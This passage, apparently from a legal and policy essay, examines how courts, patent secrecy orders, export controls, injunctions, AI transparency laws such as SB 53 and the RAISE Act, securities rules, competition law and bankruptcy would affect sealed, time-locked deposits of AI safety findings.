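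Timing also matters. Folkman thought that people have no duty to keep their papers "subpoena-ready", but that encrypting them to defeat a subpoena they had already received would be contempt of court. A Canadian reader, Alejandro Manevich, objected that someone who deliberately makes himself unable to comply with future court orders should not be able to use that inability as a defence. American law partly supports this objection, because it is a crime to conceal records with intent to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun. A laboratory has a good defence to that charge if it sealed a finding to give companies time for repairs, but not if it sealed evidence of an accident shortly before the regulators arrived. How a court would treat a time lock set up in good faith is untested.

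Placing trustees in different countries makes it harder for one court to collect enough shares of the key. If any three of five trustees can rebuild the key, no country should have more than two trustees. A determined government can still ask the other countries for help, as the British did in 2011, so the arrangement mainly adds delay and a hearing before a second judge. It also fails if the depositor has a contractual right to demand the key, because a court can order the depositor to use that right.

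None of this justifies making deposits that courts cannot open. Someone injured by an AI system may have a strong claim to see a sealed report that predicted the injury. A court can let both sides read the report under a confidentiality order, which spreads a hazard much less than publication does.

### Secrecy orders

The U.S. government's clearest power to suppress a private invention comes from patent law. When the head of an interested government agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must withhold publication and the patent for as long as national security requires, according to the Federal Register (2025). An inventor who discloses the invention anyway can lose the patent rights and go to prison.

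The Federation of American Scientists counted 5,792 orders in effect in 2018. The latest figure, from the video transcript *Your patent sucks*, is 6,543. *Your patent sucks* also reports 18 "John Doe" orders in fiscal year 2025, which apply to private inventors whose work the government neither funded nor owned. The Federation calls these orders constitutionally suspect because they restrain a private citizen's speech in advance.

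A secrecy order lasts a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly, so it has a review date but no backstop date and can last for decades. When the Federation asked whether any of the inventions released in 2018 had later been patented, the patent office had no record of one.

These orders attach to patent applications, so they don't reach researchers who deposit a paper about a faulty test without seeking a patent. They could reach a company that applies to patent a new safeguard and seals the related research. If an order arrived before the backstop date, the custodian would probably have to keep the research sealed. If the company had already published a time-locked copy, which nobody can recall, it could not fully obey. No court seems to have faced that situation.

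Outside the patent system, American courts rarely forbid publication in advance. In a famous exception, a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* in March 1979 from printing an article, based on public sources, about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. A court order, like a deposit, can fail to keep a finding secret if someone else rediscovers it.

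### Export controls

Export rules apply to technical information as well as goods. Under the main American regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. Most AI safety findings are probably not on the control lists, but findings about weapons or some kinds of cyberattack might be.

Sealing a finding can make its legal position worse. The American rules exempt published information and basic research that its authors are free to publish. A deposited paper is not yet public, and its authors may have agreed not to publish it for eighteen months. The research exemption can lapse when researchers accept restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. No one has tested whether a promise made to a custodian for safety reasons counts as such a restriction.

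Encryption helps more with export controls than it does against a subpoena. Since 2016, US export regulations have not treated sending properly encrypted, unclassified technology abroad as an export, as long as only the sender and intended recipient can decrypt it and it is not deliberately stored in certain countries. Giving a foreigner the key to read it may still require a licence. The regulations don't address a foreign trustee who holds one share of a key and can't decrypt anything alone, so a depositor with a controlled finding should ask for a ruling before handing out shares.

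In 2012 the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier that under export law he needed a licence to send his bird flu paper to *Science*. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence that April. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling whether a scientist needs a licence to publish. The appeals court considered the question moot because the government had already granted the licence.

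### The Megamos injunction

A private company can also delay a paper. In 2013 Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two colleagues in the Netherlands planned to present weaknesses they had found in Megamos Crypto, a chip meant to stop thieves from starting a car without its key. They had told the chip's manufacturer about the weaknesses roughly nine months before the conference. Volkswagen, which used the chip in its cars, asked them to leave out the secret algorithm, and they refused.

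According to York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*, an English judge granted an interim injunction that June, which stopped the paper until a full trial. The researchers had worked out the algorithm from software that anyone could buy online. The judge thought that whoever made the software had probably obtained the algorithm improperly, and that the researchers should have realised this. He also weighed their freedom to publish against the risk of car theft.

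The trial never took place. After two years of negotiation, the researchers published the paper in August 2015 with one sentence removed. Until then, the two sides' disagreement over what to redact had kept the rest of the paper from other security researchers. A deposit might have helped, because the researchers could have published most of the paper in 2013 and sealed the disputed passage with a custodian until an agreed date.

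The outcome also depended on the country. In 2008 a Dutch court had refused to stop a team that included Garcia from publishing a paper about flaws in a widely used smart card. The chip's maker argued that publication would cause great damage, and the court answered that the damage came from selling a flawed chip.

The Megamos case gives depositors another reason to keep the subject out of the first public notice. If a notice names a product and gives a release date eighteen months away, the product's maker has that long to look for a sympathetic court. An English injunction can also bind a custodian that knows about it, even if the custodian was not a party to the case. A custodian abroad might be free to publish, but the researchers could break the order by asking it to.

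### Researchers without permission

Outside researchers who test an AI company's models face legal risk before they have anything to deposit. The terms of service usually forbid bypassing safeguards, so a researcher who looks for jailbreaks may breach the contract, and the company can close the account or sue. American laws against computer intrusion and bypassing copy protection add some risk of prosecution, although the Justice Department has said since 2022 that it will not charge security researchers who act in good faith.

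In 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer researchers a legal and a technical "safe harbour". Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws. Under the technical one, it would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work, and an independent body could decide who qualified or hear appeals. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

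A safe harbour would make deposits safer to use, but only if its disclosure rules allowed them. A company might protect researchers who report a flaw to it privately but not those who also send the report to a library for publication on a set date. Without protection, a deposit can hurt the researcher who made it, because it is a dated, detailed record of how they broke the company's terms. One company's promise would also leave other companies free to sue over a flaw that affects them all.

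Employees have a different problem, because their employer may own the finding and a confidentiality agreement may cover it. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, stops developers from using contracts to silence certain employees who report dangers. Morrison Foerster (2025) lists whom those employees may tell: the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, and colleagues with authority over them or over the problem. The list does not include a library that holds time-locked deposits. American trade secret law similarly protects someone who reveals a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but not someone who arranges for its later publication. An employee who fears suppression would be wise to go to a lawyer or a regulator before going to a custodian.

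### Redactions on the record

Two American states have passed laws that require AI companies to keep the text they redact from their safety documents, though only California's is in force so far. Since 1 January 2026, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

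New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same terms, according to two law firms, Davis Polk and Davis Wright Tremaine (*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The state has already opened its registration website. Fines will run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). In November New York's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

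These laws supply two parts of a deposit, the public explanation and the preserved original. But the company itself keeps the original, and the redaction rules never require it to publish the redacted text. After five years it may delete that text, whereas a backstop date would release it. The rules also cover only the documents that a company has to publish, so they don't require it to explain leaving a worrying experiment out of the summary.

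States receive some information that the public doesn't. In California, large developers send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months, and Kilpatrick (2025) notes that the state's public records law does not apply to those summaries or to incident reports. New York will require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours and will also exempt them from its records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests passing such confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. More officials would then see the reports, but outside researchers still would not.

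SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, and this clause could matter more to a depositor than the rules on redaction. If a company called a model safe while its own sealed paper contradicted that, the deposit's timestamp would help prove what the company knew and when. This may deter companies from making false claims, or from depositing their research.

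#### Europe's code and the cyber incident rule

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign, has longer retention periods. The safety chapter, as published in July 2025, commits signatories to keeping detailed descriptions of their model evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and records of serious incidents for at least five. They must show this material to the EU's AI Office on request. Where the public needs information to assess or reduce a serious risk, signatories publish summaries but may remove sensitive details. The code sets no date for restoring those details.

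An American securities rule comes closer to a deposit because the secrecy it allows has a time limit. As adopted in 2023, it gives a listed company four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors. The US Attorney General can delay this by telling the regulator in writing that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can add another 30. A last extension of up to 60 days requires extraordinary circumstances and a threat to national security. After 120 days, only the regulator can grant more time.

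AT&T used the rule in 2024 after hackers copied call records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and the company announced the theft in July. The rule lets someone outside the company decide whether to delay, caps each extension and makes disclosure the default. A deposit agreement could copy all three features. But the company has to tell investors only what happened and how it affects the business, and it can leave out technical details that would get in the way of repairs.

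| Arrangement | Who keeps the full material | Who else can see it | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act redactions | The company, for five years | Investigators with legal authority | The company may delete it |
| EU code of practice | The company, for ten years (five for incidents) | The AI Office, on request | The commitment to keep it lapses |
| US cyber incident rule | The company | The Justice Department, as far as it needs to decide on a delay | The company discloses the incident, without technical details |
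| Deposit with a backstop date | A custodian | Reviewers named in the agreement | The custodian publishes the finding |

Neither California nor New York has turned its retention duty into escrow, but either could do so by requiring companies to send the unredacted text to a custodian and publish it in the fifth year unless a regulator objects.

### Investors, rivals and creditors

A listed AI company that seals a finding may have to tell its investors something about it. American law punishes statements that mislead by omission, though it doesn't require companies to announce every important fact at once. In 2018, Google found a flaw in its social network Google+ and kept quiet about it. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. Investors sued, an appeals court let the case proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled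 it for $350 million. An AI company could likewise face liability if it warned that its safeguards "might" fail when a sealed paper showed that they already had. It could usually correct the warning without revealing how they failed.

European law is stricter. It generally requires a listed company to publish inside information as soon as possible, and allows delay only if the company has a legitimate reason, does not mislead the public and can keep the information confidential. If the information leaks, the company has to disclose it. Trustees and reviewers on both continents also need to be careful, since anyone who knows that a damaging finding is due for release could profit by selling the company's shares first.

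Competition law becomes relevant when rivals agree on the delay. Companies that share a faulty test have a good reason to coordinate its replacement. American regulators said in 2014 that exchanging technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law if the companies designed the exchange properly. An agreement to withhold information from customers or delay safety improvements is much riskier. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. To avoid such problems, an outside coordinator should set the disclosure date and deal with each company separately, and the companies should not discuss prices or launch plans. Whether the authorities would accept a shared deposit arranged this way is untested.

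Bankruptcy raises the question of who owns the finding. When an American company goes bankrupt, the law automatically stops others from taking control of its property, and its administrators can abandon many of its unfinished contracts. Creditors might argue that a sealed finding is a trade secret and that publishing it would destroy something they could sell. A depositor can weaken this argument if, on the day of the deposit and while still solvent, it gives the custodian an irrevocable licence to publish. American law protects people who hold licences to a bankrupt company's intellectual property, including their rights to material held in escrow, but the protection was written with software customers in mind, and nobody appears to have tested it on a promise to publish.

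If the custodian goes bankrupt, the deposit normally belongs to someone else, so creditors should not be able to sell it. They can still delay its release while a court handles the bankruptcy, and there may be nobody paying for the servers in the meantime. A second library with a copy of the encrypted file could carry on without waiting for the court.
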